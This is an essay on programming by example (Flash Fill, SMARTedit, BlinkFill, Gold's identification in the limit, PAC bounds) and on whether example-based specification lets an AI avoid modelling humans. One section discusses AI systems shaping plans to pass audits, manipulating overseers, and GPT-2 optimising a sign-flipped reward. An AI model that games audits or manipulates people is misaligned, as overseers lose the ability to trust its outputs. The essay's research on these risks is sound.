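# Programming by Example as a Way to Specify Tasks Without Language

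## What programming by example is, and the case for specifying tasks without words

In programming by example, a person gets a program without writing one. They give a computer a few inputs and the output they want for each, and the computer infers a program that turns such inputs into such outputs. This is a form of program synthesis, the field that studies how to construct programs automatically from a specification. Traditionally the specification was a logical formula. In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain (2019) explain that the formula for a sorting program states that the output list must be a permutation of the input list and must be in order. They report that 99% of computer users do not know how to program. Few of those users could write such a formula, but most could type out a short list and its sorted version.

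Many people have used programming by example in Microsoft Excel without knowing its name. With Flash Fill, a user types one full name next to columns of first and last names and starts on the next one, and Excel fills in the rest (Microsoft, *Using Flash Fill in Excel*). A newer feature offers a formula for the column. Solodkin (2023) demonstrates it in *More on Formula by Example* by reversing first and last names.

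In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) gives the example of a user who has a column of names in mixed formats and wants each one as a surname and an initial. She types "Yahav, E." next to "Dr. Eran Yahav" and "Fisher, K." next to "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher". She wants the computer to convert the names below them, which are "Bill Gates, Sr.", "George Ciprian Necula" and "Ken McMillan, II".

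A synthesizer takes her two examples and returns a program. A program here is any rule that produces an output from an entry in the column, and it is consistent if it gives the right output on every example shown. Very many programs are consistent with two rows. One takes the last word, adds a comma, and then adds the initial of the second word, but for other entries it would produce "Necula, C." and "Sr., G." Another, which is silly but also consistent, prints "Fisher, K." for any entry with two full stops and "Yahav, E." for everything else. The program the user has in mind takes the initial of the first word that has no full stop after it, and for the surname it takes the word before a comma, or the last word if there is no comma. Nothing in the two rows favours this program over the others.

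The version space is the set of all programs consistent with the examples. Each new example eliminates the programs that produce the wrong output for it. If the user corrects "Necula, C." to "Necula, G.", for instance, that eliminates every program that always takes the second word's initial. The synthesizer can only return programs written in its domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task, so that language determines which programs are in the version space at the start.

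The choice of programming language can matter more than the examples do. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) uses the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16, where the intended program is squaring. If the language has only a variable x, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication, squaring is the only function that fits. This is because three points determine any polynomial of degree two or less, and any higher-degree polynomial in this language is at least 64 at x = 4. If the language also has subtraction, x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all three examples but gives 31 at x = 5, where squaring gives 25.

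When several programs fit the examples, the synthesizer chooses among them using a prior, which is a ranking or probability over programs fixed before any example comes in. *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, by Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, describes a text-editing system that does this. SMARTedit records a user's actions one by one, which its makers call programming by demonstration, but each action is also an example, with the text before it as input and the text after it as output. A user who wants to remove the comments from a web page moves the cursor to the first comment and presses the delete key fifteen times. This fits both "delete fifteen characters" and "delete up to the closing mark". SMARTedit gives each function a prior probability (a low one for jumps to a fixed line number, since users rarely want those) and adds up the probabilities of all functions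 that lead to the same result. After one demonstration, the correct next cursor movement ranked first with a probability of 40%. After the second comment, its probability was 100%, although the version space still held several functions, because they all moved the cursor to the same place.

Researchers are still working on this kind of ambiguity. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), a user called Alice edits one photograph to blur every face except her own, but a program that blurs every face that isn't smiling would produce the same picture.

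### Human models and the reasons to avoid them

Programming by example interests AI safety researchers because of a worry about what an advanced system would know about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) begin by observing that human values are hard to write down. Safety researchers have therefore mostly proposed that a system should learn them from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call the result a human model, and also use the term for models that imitate other aspects of human thinking. They distinguish a human model from what people actually want on reflection. The model captures a procedure for judging, such as a very accurate predictor of whether people would approve of an outcome described to them. What people approve of mostly matches what they really want, but problems arise in the cases where it doesn't.

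An audit can be less informative when the system being audited has a model of human judgement. Suppose a system with general abilities designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its makers test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments. If the system has information about transit but none about human judgement, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a plan that is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the plan may be partly shaped to pass inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which raises the score but makes it less informative. In statistical terms, the system's outputs share more information with the auditors' judgement, so the audit is less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the problem never goes away completely, because developers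 who keep rejecting systems whose output looks bad are also selecting for output that looks good. But that pressure acts only when someone audits and redesigns the system, and they expect it to be much weaker than the system's own optimisation against an internal model of its judges.

Manipulation is the more obvious danger. A good psychological model makes it easier to find people's mistakes, hide things from them, or steer their reactions, and Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with accurate models of humans is close in design to one that uses them for manipulation. One reader replied that this sounded like magical thinking, since nobody would tell a police statistician to stop predicting which crimes get solved because the software is "close" to one that plans the perfect crime. Garrabrant later restated the closeness in terms of oversight. An overseer may be able to tell whether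 a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether its reasoning about people is honest or manipulative. This version seems stronger, since it doesn't require that systems drift from one design into the other.

When developers make a mistake, the system's behaviour still depends on what it knows, and Kumar and Garrabrant would also rather it did not depend on human preferences. A system that accidentally maximises something abstract, such as puzzle solving, would be bad, but one that maximises a measure of human preference with the sign reversed would be worse. OpenAI had a small accident of this sort when it trained its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural, and while the researchers slept the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that raters had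 been told to mark lowest. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system whose goals accurately reflect human values gives hostile parties something to threaten. They also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, or might contain an agent with aims of its own, though they think the latter adds little risk.

They have substantial doubts of their own and don't present any of this as decisive. Tasks contain information about the people who set them. A transit network is designed for human passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. Explicit objectives also tend to leave out things people care about, which is why researchers wanted machines to learn from people. It is also hard to see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans. They write that the position needs a way for people, or systems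 that do not model people, to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks".

A reader of the post extended the argument about usefulness. Selecting the behaviour people want from all those a system might have takes many bits of information, each of which halves the possibilities. The most useful systems will have the most bits. But a system with that much information about what people want understands people very well, even if nobody set out to model them. Avoiding human models therefore limits performance, and developers would have to be willing to accept that limit.

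This argument is persuasive about the amount of information but less so about its kind. The program that turns "Ken McMillan, II" into "McMillan, K." reflects quite a few choices about what the user wants, but it cannot be used to predict what she will believe or approve of. The objection does hold for a transit network or a sales pitch, where the right behaviour depends on how people will react.

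### The argument from examples

Programming by example might supply the missing step from vague tasks to human-independent ones. Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss it, and the builders of FlashFill and SMARTedit wanted to spare people tedious work. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to recommend examples for this purpose.

1. A system can understand words only with a model of the people who use them, whereas an example fixes only that this input must give this output.
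2. Examples, plus a program space not derived from people, suffice to pick out the intended program.
3. The learner need not use the fact that a person chose these examples.
4. So a system instructed by examples needs no human model.

Premise 1 is somewhat intuitive. A system needs some model of what people count as tidy to follow "Tidy up these names," but it can process "Fisher, K." as a string. But people also teach each other by example, and the learner then relies on prior knowledge to interpret the examples. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, studied Excel help forums and found that most novices specified the program they wanted with input-output examples alone. The experts who answered knew what spreadsheets are for, yet the exchange often took several rounds over several days. Gulwani and colleagues replaced the expert with a synthesizer,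 so whatever the expert knew about sensible requests now has to come from the synthesizer's programming language and its ranking of candidate programs, or from more examples.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Gulwani and Jain compared several priors on 640 data-formatting tasks from real customers. Given one example, a synthesizer that preferred the shortest program ranked a correct one first on 37% of the tasks, while a ranking learned from about 100 other customer tasks did so on 65%. With two examples, the figures were 69% and 81%. A second example thus made up for much of what the human-derived ranking had supplied, which is encouraging for the premise. But every prior worked within a language that its designers had built for tasks of this type, so none of these figures measures performance in a program space free of human influence. Even a ranker that chose at random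 reached 60% with two examples, which suggests that the language had already excluded many unwanted programs.

Premise 3 is easiest to accept when nobody chose the order of the examples. If our user types the first two rows because they come first, her choice of rows carries little information. If she looked for an awkward entry and settled on "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher", with its title and middle initial, her choice carries information about which complications matter to her. This is consistent with the premise, which requires only that the learner can work without that information.

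Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is narrower than it seems, because it concerns only how the system receives its instructions. A transit-planning system that took its instructions entirely from examples might still have to learn how passengers behave to do its job.

### Three grades of human information

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a human model. In the replies to Kumar and Garrabrant, one reader doubted that modelling humans is avoidable, since practically any set of concepts people use is implicitly human, except possibly quantum field theory. Another replied that the purpose was to avoid particular hazards, and that a notion of "human-independent" that permits only fundamental physics must be the wrong one. The second reply seems right, and it suggests sorting the human information in a synthesizer by the hazards it brings.

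The mildest grade is a human-shaped prior, which reflects what people want or find natural without representing any person. Lau and colleagues deliberately gave SMARTedit one by building its version space to hold "only the programs that users might want to write". Gulwani and Jain describe rankings that favour programs whose outputs look like years or people's names. The doubt about leaking applies fully here, since such a prior is a record of human purposes. There is little risk of manipulation, because knowing that people seldom want a fixed line number doesn't help a system deceive them. A bug that reversed the ranking would fill the user's column with "Yahav, E.", which is a nuisance, but the same bug could do real harm in a system that chooses among more consequential programs.

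Whether a human-shaped prior weakens audits depends on where it came from. In training their ranker, Gulwani and Jain counted a program as correct if it got all the other rows of the task right, which in the student analogy corresponds to studying the material. They also propose to keep improving such rankings with feedback from use. If that feedback consisted of which results users accepted, the ranking would begin to favour programs whose errors users overlook, which is a small instance of the audit problem. They can also fit a ranking to a single user or organisation, for example by favouring programs that read dates in the European order. Such a prior contains information about a particular user or organisation, but it is still only a ranking of programs.

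A model of the teacher is an explicit representation, inside the learner, of how the person giving the examples chooses them. A synthesizer with such a model could infer that a user who wanted middle initials kept would have shown a row where one is kept. The three main worries about these models all apply in a narrow form. The person who gives the examples usually also checks the result, so a model of which rows she finds worth showing is also a rough guide to which rows she will check. The model gives the system little opportunity to manipulate her while it receives a fixed list of examples, but more once it can ask her questions. If a bug makes the model wrong, the learner will draw confident conclusions from choices she never made.

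A general human model is knowledge that lets a system predict what people will believe, approve of or do. The predictor of yes/no approval is one, and every worry Kumar and Garrabrant raise applies fully to it, including those about suffering and hidden agents. Those two worries would make little sense for a table of probabilities for cursor movements.

FlashFill and SMARTedit support step 4, at least for small tasks, if it means only that a system instructed by examples needs no general model of humans. SMARTedit learned to reformat mailing addresses and convert files between formats from one to three demonstrations, and it could predict nothing about its user except her next edit. The two systems don't support the stronger claim that such a system needs no human information at all, because people's purposes shaped both of them throughout.

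## How FlashFill turns a few examples into a program

Sumit Gulwani published FlashFill's language, search method and ranking rules, so readers can see where people's purposes entered the system. Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* traces the system to a flight in December 2009, when a businesswoman in the next seat asked Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher, how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names in Excel. He didn't know, but at home he found hundreds of help topics on Excel and decided to work on the problem. His prototype, an add-in called QuickCode, became the Flash Fill feature of Excel 2013. Researchers usually call the synthesizer inside that feature "FlashFill".

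Gulwani explained the main difficulty to Gantenbein using the name of a colleague, Rick Rashid. If a user types "Rashid, R" next to "Rick Rashid", the R could come from either name. A person assumes that it stands for Rick, but the synthesizer needs some other way to infer that.

### The language of string programs

A FlashFill program joins pieces of text from left to right. Each piece is either a constant, which is the same in every row, such as a comma and a space, or a substring copied from the entry. The program identifies a substring by its start and end positions. Gulwani's language has two ways to specify a position. The simpler way is to count characters from either end of the entry. The other, written Pos(r₁, r₂, c), gives the c-th place in the entry where the text just before matches the pattern r₁ and the text just after matches r₂. If c is negative, the count runs from the right.

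Patterns are short sequences of tokens, and a token stands for something like a run of digits, a run of capital letters, a comma or the start of the entry. If v is the entry and ε is an empty pattern that matches anywhere, the program the user probably wants for "Rashid, R" is

SubStr(v, Pos(Space, ε, −1), Pos(End, ε, 1)) + ", " + SubStr(v, Pos(Start, ε, 1), Pos(Capitals, ε, 1)).

The first piece goes from just after the last space to the end of the entry. The last piece goes from the start of the entry to just after the first run of capitals.

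Describing a substring by its surroundings is often easier than describing the substring itself. One forum user wanted to extract quantities from a column of groceries, such as "3.6 OZ" from "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ" and "5 Z" from "FRENCH WORCESTERSHIRE 5 Z". No pattern in the language covers all such quantities, but each one starts at the first number and runs to the end of the entry.

The language also has conditionals and loops. A conditional can test whether an entry has three runs of digits, then add the area code 425 to "235 7654" and leave "323-708-7700" unchanged. A loop can collect each capital letter in "International Business Machines" to produce "IBM". Gulwani left out some common features of text patterns, such as matching either of two alternatives, because FlashFill must be able to list every pattern that matches at a given place.

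### How FlashFill stores every program that fits

Even one example fits too many programs to list, so FlashFill stores them in a graph. If the example turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R", the graph has ten points, one before the first of the output's nine characters and one after each character. An arrow runs from every point to every later one, which makes 45 arrows. Each arrow corresponds to a stretch of the output, and its label holds all the instructions that would produce that stretch. The 21 stretches that contain the comma can only be produced as constants, because "Rick Rashid" has no comma. The other 24 all occur in "Rick Rashid", so a program could produce them either as constants or by copying.

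Following any route from the first point to the last, and taking one instruction from each arrow, gives a consistent program. There are 256 routes, not counting the choice of instructions. Each extra character doubles the number of routes, while the number of arrows grows only with the square of the length.

The labels need compression too. *BlinkFill* (Singh, 2016) describes a later synthesizer with a similar language, in which there are over a thousand ways to specify where "India" begins in "Mumbai, India" and over a thousand ways to specify where it ends. Because any start can go with any end, there are more than a million ways to copy the word, and the synthesizer can represent them all by storing the two lists separately.

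This approach, called version space algebra, represents a version space by small independent sets and rules for combining them. Lau and colleagues used it in SMARTedit, where the user demonstrates each step, and Gulwani later adapted it for users who supply only the finished output. In an extended version of FlashFill, Gulwani and colleagues found that a structure averaging only 600 symbols typically represented about 10²⁰ programs.

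### What a second example removes

If the user also types "Gates, B" next to "Bill Gates", FlashFill builds a second graph and intersects it with the first. It pairs each arrow in one graph with each arrow in the other, and keeps a pair only if a single instruction produces both stretches of output.

The comma has to come from a constant, and the only strings containing a comma that appear in both outputs are "," and ", ". Every surviving program therefore prints one of those two, which eliminates the programs that always print ", R". The program must copy the final letter from the input, because it is R in one output and B in the other. The only B in "Bill Gates" is the first capital, and no instruction picks out the first capital in one entry and the second in the other, so the R must also come from the first capital in its entry.

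Here are seven of the programs that fit the first example, with what they produce for two other names.

| Program | "Bill Gates" | "Kathleen S. Fisher" |
|---|---|---|
| Always print "Rashid, R" | Rashid, R | Rashid, R |
| Last word, then ", R" | Gates, R | Fisher, R |
| Last word, ", ", second capital | Gates, G | Fisher, S |
| Last word, ", ", first letter | Gates, B | Fisher, K |
| All after the first space, ", ", first letter | Gates, B | S. Fisher, K |
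| Second word, ", ", first letter | Gates, B | S, K |
| All from the sixth character on, ", ", first letter | Gates, B | een S. Fisher, K |

The last four programs also fit the second example. The one that starts at the sixth character fits only because "Rick" and "Bill" both have four letters. Because "Rashid" and "Gates" both have "a" as their second letter, a stranger program also fits both examples. It copies the second capital, prints a constant "a", and continues from the eighth character, so it would turn "Jane Fisher" into "Fasher, J".

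Intersection requires much more computation as examples accumulate, because each new graph multiplies the number of possible pairs. *NoFAQ* (2016), which presents a system that learns to repair faulty computer commands, points out that FlashFill's method takes exponential time in the number of examples. This matters little if users give only two or three examples.

When no program without conditionals fits all the examples, FlashFill sorts them into groups. It starts with each example in its own group and merges groups that have a program in common, aiming for as few groups as possible. It then looks for a test that tells the groups apart, such as the number of runs of digits in a phone number. If it cannot find one, it checks whether the user has made a mistake. In one of Gulwani's cases, a user typed "Kimberley, J." for "Kimberly Jones". The other two examples shared a program, and no test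 separated the Kimberly row from theirs, so FlashFill suggested "Kimberly, J." instead.

### How FlashFill ranks what is left

Gulwani's original ranking was a set of handwritten rules about simplicity:

- Programs with fewer pieces rank higher.
- Copying from the entry ranks above printing a constant, since text that appears in both the entry and the output is unlikely to be there by coincidence.
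- A position described by its surroundings ranks above a fixed count of characters.
- The start and end of an entry rank above all other tokens, and a token for a broad class of characters ranks above one for a narrower class.

After the two examples, these rules correctly put the program that produces "Fasher" far down the list, because it needs so many pieces, and demote the program that counts to the sixth character. But they don't determine whether to start after the first space or the last one. For "Oege de Moor", starting after the first space gives "de Moor, O" and starting after the last gives "Moor, O", while for "Kathleen S. Fisher" only starting after the last space works.

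After one example, the rules conflict. The rule about fewer pieces favours a constant ", R", and alone it would favour printing "Rashid, R" in every row. The rule about copying favours taking the R from the entry. Gulwani describes the ranking as a partial order, which leaves some pairs of programs unranked, and says some of the choices are subjective but work well. If the program does copy the R, the ranking favours the one in Rick because it is at the start of the entry, so a general rule about position picks out the initial without any knowledge of what an initial is.

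*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) uses machine learning to produce the ranking instead. Its training method tries to rank at least one correct program above all the incorrect ones. This is easier than ranking every correct program above every incorrect one, and it is enough because the synthesizer runs only the top-ranked program.

### How many examples users had to give

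Gulwani tested the 2011 system on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel product team. Most tasks needed only one round of interaction if the user began with an example of each format in the column, and there were usually one to three formats. The hardest case took four rounds, and no task needed more than ten examples. FlashFill later gained a learned ranking, and it needed 1.53 examples on average when Singh compared it with BlinkFill on 207 tasks from similar sources.

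These tasks came from the same kinds of sources that had guided the language's design, so the results are probably better than they would be on tasks chosen another way. *Transduce* (2024), a study from outside Microsoft, compares Excel's Flash Fill with a rival synthesizer on 44 invented tasks, none of which needed operations such as capitalizing letters. Flash Fill solved 75% of them, with 1.36 examples on average, and the rival solved 89%. The rival's developers put together the comparison, so it may be biased against Flash Fill. Still, it suggests that FlashFill needs very few examples when it succeeds, and that it fails on some tasks.

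Gulwani likewise never came across a task that his language could express but his algorithm failed to learn. The failures were tasks outside the language, and most of them depended on what the text meant, such as finding the day of the week for a date.

### Where human knowledge entered

Gulwani and colleagues first study forums or users to find tasks that people struggle with and can describe by examples, then design a language for those tasks. In one thread that Gulwani describes, a user wanted the phone number from entries like "John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000 - - 453442-00 06-23-2009". An expert first suggested taking the twelve characters after the square bracket, but the next entry had no bracket. The expert's second program looked for the first hyphen and failed on the name "GEDA-MARY". The third matched three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and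 the user was satisfied. A program that accepted only digits in place of those characters would have worked just as well on her sheet. Gulwani concluded that users can't be expected to foresee the awkward rows, and that the synthesizer only has to find a program that works on the rows they have.

The tokens also contain a lot of human knowledge. FlashFill has tokens for digits, capitals, spaces, hyphens, slashes, commas and brackets, which people use to separate the parts of names, dates, phone numbers and file paths. A designer who knew nothing about offices might have chosen runs of vowels, or letters from A to M, which are easy to define but would make phone numbers much harder to process.

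Singh and Gulwani (2012), in *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples*, extended FlashFill's language so that programs could look up background knowledge in tables. To turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008", the synthesizer uses a table of the months and another of the endings for the numbers 1 to 31. Gulwani and colleagues report that this version learned each of more than 50 tasks from at most three examples, and 70% of them from one.

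### Using the rest of the column

BlinkFill also uses the rows for which the user has given no output. Its program must be consistent with the examples, and every sub-expression must belong to a set G(D, L), which BlinkFill computes from its language L and the whole column D. This set contains the patterns that all the rows share.

One user wanted to add a missing bracket to medical billing codes and gave the example "[CPT-00350" → "[CPT-00350]". Another row already read "[CPT-11536]". From that one example, FlashFill learns to add a bracket to every row, so the row that already had a closing bracket ends up with two. BlinkFill finds that every row begins with "[CPT-" and some digits, so it copies only that part and then adds a bracket, which is right for both kinds of row. BlinkFill also learns new tokens from the column, so it can extract the text between "nextData" and "moreInfo" when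 those words appear in every row. FlashFill cannot do this because its list of tokens is fixed.

On the 207 tasks, BlinkFill needed 1.27 examples on average, compared with FlashFill's 1.53, and was 41 times faster on average. It has no conditionals or loops, but Singh reports that the tasks it supports account for more than 88% of the real FlashFill tasks from the Excel team. BlinkFill needed fewer examples even though FlashFill used a highly tuned ranking learned from tasks, so the column itself can supply some of the information that would otherwise have to come from a ranking. The column's regularities are also human conventions, but BlinkFill can detect that every row starts with "[CPT-" without any information about what a billing code is.

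### "Maruary" and "Ms Wolfram"

FlashFill's errors are often the best evidence of what its prior contains. In *Flash Fill*, a post on Microsoft's Excel forum, Amairah (2019) complained about the tool's suggestions for turning abbreviated month names into full ones. *Maniposynth* (Hempel and Chugh, 2022) quotes the result as "January, Febuary, Maruary". The program evidently copies the entry and adds "uary". It ranks very highly under Gulwani's rules because it has only two pieces and copies as much as it can.

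More examples would not have helped the 2011 system. If the user typed the correct "February" next, no single program would fit both rows, because "Jan" needs "uary" and "Feb" needs "ruary". FlashFill would then need a test to tell "Jan" from "Feb", but its tokens cannot distinguish them because both are a capital followed by two lowercase letters. The system would next look for a mistake by the user, and by the published rules it could have asked her whether she meant "Febuary".

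Wyn Hopkins, an Excel expert, replied to Amairah that the behaviour was not unexpected, because "There has to be some pattern." Hopkins suggested typing "January" and using Excel's fill handle, a different feature that does produce the list of months. Hempel and Chugh cite "Maruary" as an example of the simple but unwanted results that synthesizers produce from few examples. Their own synthesizer, which helps programmers complete code, uses probabilities taken from a compiler's source files. It tries the most recently introduced variable first because that was the most likely expression in those files. This prior also comes from people, but it reflects programmers' habits and would not help with the months.

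In another failure, the user's example was "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman", and the synthesizer turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". The program probably prints an M, adds the first letter of the first name in lower case, and then copies the surname. A constant "Mr" would have needed fewer pieces, so the preference for copying seems to have outweighed the preference for a short program. The preference for copying gives the right answer for "Rashid, R", where printing a constant R in every row would be wrong. In both cases a letter of the output also appears in the input, and a person can tell the cases apart only by knowing that "Mr" is a title.

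The program prints "Ms Wolfram" for Stephen Wolfram without using any information about gender. Always printing "Mr" instead would give Marie Curie the wrong title. If the user wanted a title that suits each person, FlashFill's language has no program that does this.

### What FlashFill implies for the argument from examples

The second premise of the argument from examples requires a program space not derived from people. FlashFill supports only the weaker claim that a few examples are usually enough when people have shaped the program space and ranking, even if the system has no representation of any person. It uses the examples, the other entries, the tokens and the ranking, but doesn't model why the user chose a particular row. The closest it comes is the check that found "Kimberley", which allows for a user mistyping an example.

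Of the two parts of the prior, the language is harder to replace with examples than the ranking, so the premise is most doubtful there. For "Rashid, R", a second example settled a choice that would otherwise have depended on the ranking, and BlinkFill got similar help from the other rows. Someone who wanted to remove human knowledge from the ranking could therefore provide more examples instead. For the months, no number of examples would have been enough, because the language had no way to distinguish one month from another. Someone had to supply a table or a richer set of tokens.

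FlashFill's prior, like SMARTedit's, poses little risk of manipulation. It contains information about how people write names and dates but not about what they will believe when they read the result, and FlashFill's programs can only cut, copy and join text. The risk is low because of these limits, so it may not be low for synthesizers that use a language model instead of a small hand-built language.

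Errors that nobody notices are a more realistic danger. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to count visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures". He gave examples in which the output was the number of visits for pages in that directory and zero for all others. FlashFill had no token for the word "pictures", yet every row came out right. When Gulwani looked at the program, he found it was counting slashes, which worked because the pages with six slashes in their addresses were exactly the ones in "pictures" on this sheet. On another sheet, the same program could give wrong but plausible totals.

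Zorn could not have discovered this by checking his results, which were all correct. Someone had to read the program, which Flash Fill makes difficult because, as Microsoft acknowledges, it provides its suggestions only as static text. Hopkins considered Excel's Power Query tool much safer because it shows the formula it has written.

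## How many examples it takes to identify a program

On Ben Zorn's sheet, a program that counted slashes and one that looked for the word "pictures" would have given the same output in every row. More rows might have separated those two, but in a general-purpose language such as Python, more than one program will always fit the examples. Any program that fits them can be given an exception that prints something else for an input not in the examples, and it will still fit. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the version space is infinite after any finite number of examples. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) makes the same point about grammars, infinitely many of which fit any set of sentences a child has heard.

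Small languages can avoid this problem because they cannot express the exceptions. Three examples were enough to determine squaring in the language with only x, 0, 1, addition and multiplication. For richer languages, theorists have either assumed an endless supply of examples and asked whether the learner eventually stops making mistakes, or fixed the number of examples and asked how wrong the learner can still be.

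### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold studied learning from an endless sequence of examples in 1967. The learner sees examples of a target function f, such as the one that turns full names into surnames and initials. Every possible input eventually appears, and the learner guesses a program after each example. It identifies f in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps the same guess and that guess is correct for every input. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class. Papazov and Flammarion (2025) explain in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that the learner must succeed whatever order the examples come in, because otherwise the order could encode the program.

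Gold showed that learning by enumeration works for many classes. It needs a computable list of programs that covers the class, and every program on the list must be total, meaning that it gives an output for every input. The learner always guesses the first program on the list that is consistent with the examples so far. Each wrong program ahead of the target gives a wrong output for some input, and the learner rules that program out for good once the input appears in an example. Only finitely many programs come before the target, so the learner settles on a correct program after finitely many changes. If a program on the list ran forever on some input, the learner could get stuck checking it.

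The order of the list acts as a prior. *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey by Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), notes that a learner may need n changes of guess to reach the nth function. For functions with yes/no outputs, it describes a better way to predict the next output, due to Barzdin and Freivalds. The learner takes a majority vote among the surviving programs in one block of the list, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and it moves on to a larger block if none survive. For the millionth function, this gives at most about 80 mistakes instead of a million. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the function's position in the list.

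No computable list of total programs covers all total computable functions. If one did, we could define f(x) as the output of program number x on input x, plus one. This f is total and computable, but it differs from every program on the list. That alone doesn't prove that the class of total computable functions is unlearnable, because some classes are learnable without such a list. Zeugmann and Zilles give the example of "self-describing" functions, whose output for the input 0 is the number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner can identify any of these functions from that one output.

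Gold proved that no computable learner identifies all total computable functions. Suppose one did. An adversary with a copy of the learner could then build a function f as follows:

1. Set f(0) = 0 and note the learner's guess.
2. Consider continuing f with zeros forever, or with ones forever. Both continuations are total computable functions, so the learner must end up with a correct program for each. No single program is correct for both, so the learner must change its guess on at least one of them.
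3. Run the learner on longer and longer stretches of zeros and of ones until its guess changes. Add that stretch to f, and repeat from step 2.

Every search ends, so f is total, and the procedure computes it. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on f, so it never settles. *Inductive Inference*, an entry in an archive of machine-checked proofs, includes a proof that failure is unavoidable even under a weaker requirement, which lets the learner keep switching programs forever as long as every program after some point is correct.

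Two learners cannot always be combined into one that identifies everything either could. One learner can identify every self-describing function, and another can identify every function that is zero from some point on, but Zeugmann and Zilles show that no learner can identify both classes. To succeed, a learner has to start with some restriction on what the target might be.

For practical tasks, a mild restriction on the target functions is enough. Papazov and Flammarion prove that enumeration works for all functions computable in polynomial time, roughly those whose running time doesn't grow too quickly as inputs get longer. These surely include almost anything a spreadsheet user would want. Gold's impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out identifying such programs, but the search would be hopelessly slow because the effort grows faster than exponentially with the size of the target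 program.

A bigger limitation is that the learner generally cannot determine when it has reached its final hypothesis. Suppose the target is a function that outputs 0 from some point on, and its first thousand outputs are all 0. The function might output 0 everywhere, or it might output 7 for the next input. A learner for this class will eventually be right, but no number of examples can show that its current hypothesis is final. The lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* compare the learner to scientists, who drop a hypothesis when an observation contradicts it but can never confirm that one is correct.

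### Learning from positive examples alone

In some tasks, the examples provide less information than input-output pairs do. A user who wants a program that recognises valid product codes might supply only a column of valid codes. These are positive examples, meaning strings that belong to the target set, which theorists call a language. A program that accepts every string will fit any number of positive examples.

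Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of the strings s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. An adversary shows s₁ repeatedly until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁. The learner must eventually guess this because that language could be the target. The adversary then shows s₂ until the learner guesses the language that contains only s₁ and s₂, and continues in this way with each new string. The adversary eventually shows every string of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

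Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles note that Gold was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak. Children hear "He's taller than she is", and apparently nobody needs to tell them that "He is taller than she's" is wrong. Hsu and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity can explain this. Their learner adds the length of a grammar to the length of a code for the sentences it has heard, given that grammar, and chooses the grammar with the smallest total. A grammar that allows contractions everywhere is shorter, but it makes the code longer because it leaves room for sentences that nobody says. With enough data, the stricter grammar saves more in code than it adds in grammar length, so the learner chooses it.

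The same calculation works for product codes. Suppose a loose pattern allows 1,024 codes and a strict one allows 16, all equally likely. Each example then takes 10 bits to specify under the loose pattern and 4 under the strict one. If the strict pattern takes 40 more bits to write down, it gives a shorter total description once there are seven examples.

This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because Hsu and colleagues assume that a computable random process generates the examples, whereas Gold allowed an adversary to choose them. The absence of other codes from the examples is evidence only if those codes would probably have appeared there. If the user copied her examples from one department's order forms, the strict pattern might describe only that department's codes. The learner therefore needs an assumption about where its examples come from, even if that assumption doesn't include a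 model of a person.

A user who only wants more strings of the same kind can give the learner less information. Papazov and Flammarion cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, under broad conditions, a learner given only positive examples can eventually generate strings from the target language, even when it cannot identify the language.

### How many random examples are enough

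Spreadsheet users need a program after finitely many examples, and they can often tolerate a few errors. In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs to be likely to produce a nearly right program. He assumed that the examples are a random sample from the same source as the program's later inputs. A program's error is the probability that it gives the wrong output for a random input from that source.

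Suppose the target is one of the programs that fit in b bits, of which there are about 2ᵇ. Call a program bad if its error is more than ε. A bad program gives the right output on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any bad program survives is therefore at most 2ᵇe^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

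m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, any consistent program the learner returns will have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

If b = 100 and both ε and δ are 0.05, the formula gives roughly 1,450 examples. A hundred bits is only about 14 characters of plain text. Program length accounts for nearly all of the total, since each bit adds about 14 examples, while requiring 95% confidence adds only 60 altogether. The learner doesn't need to know the length in advance. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound for a learner that tries programs from the shortest up and stops at the first consistent one. That bound is about 1,640 examples for a 100-bit target.

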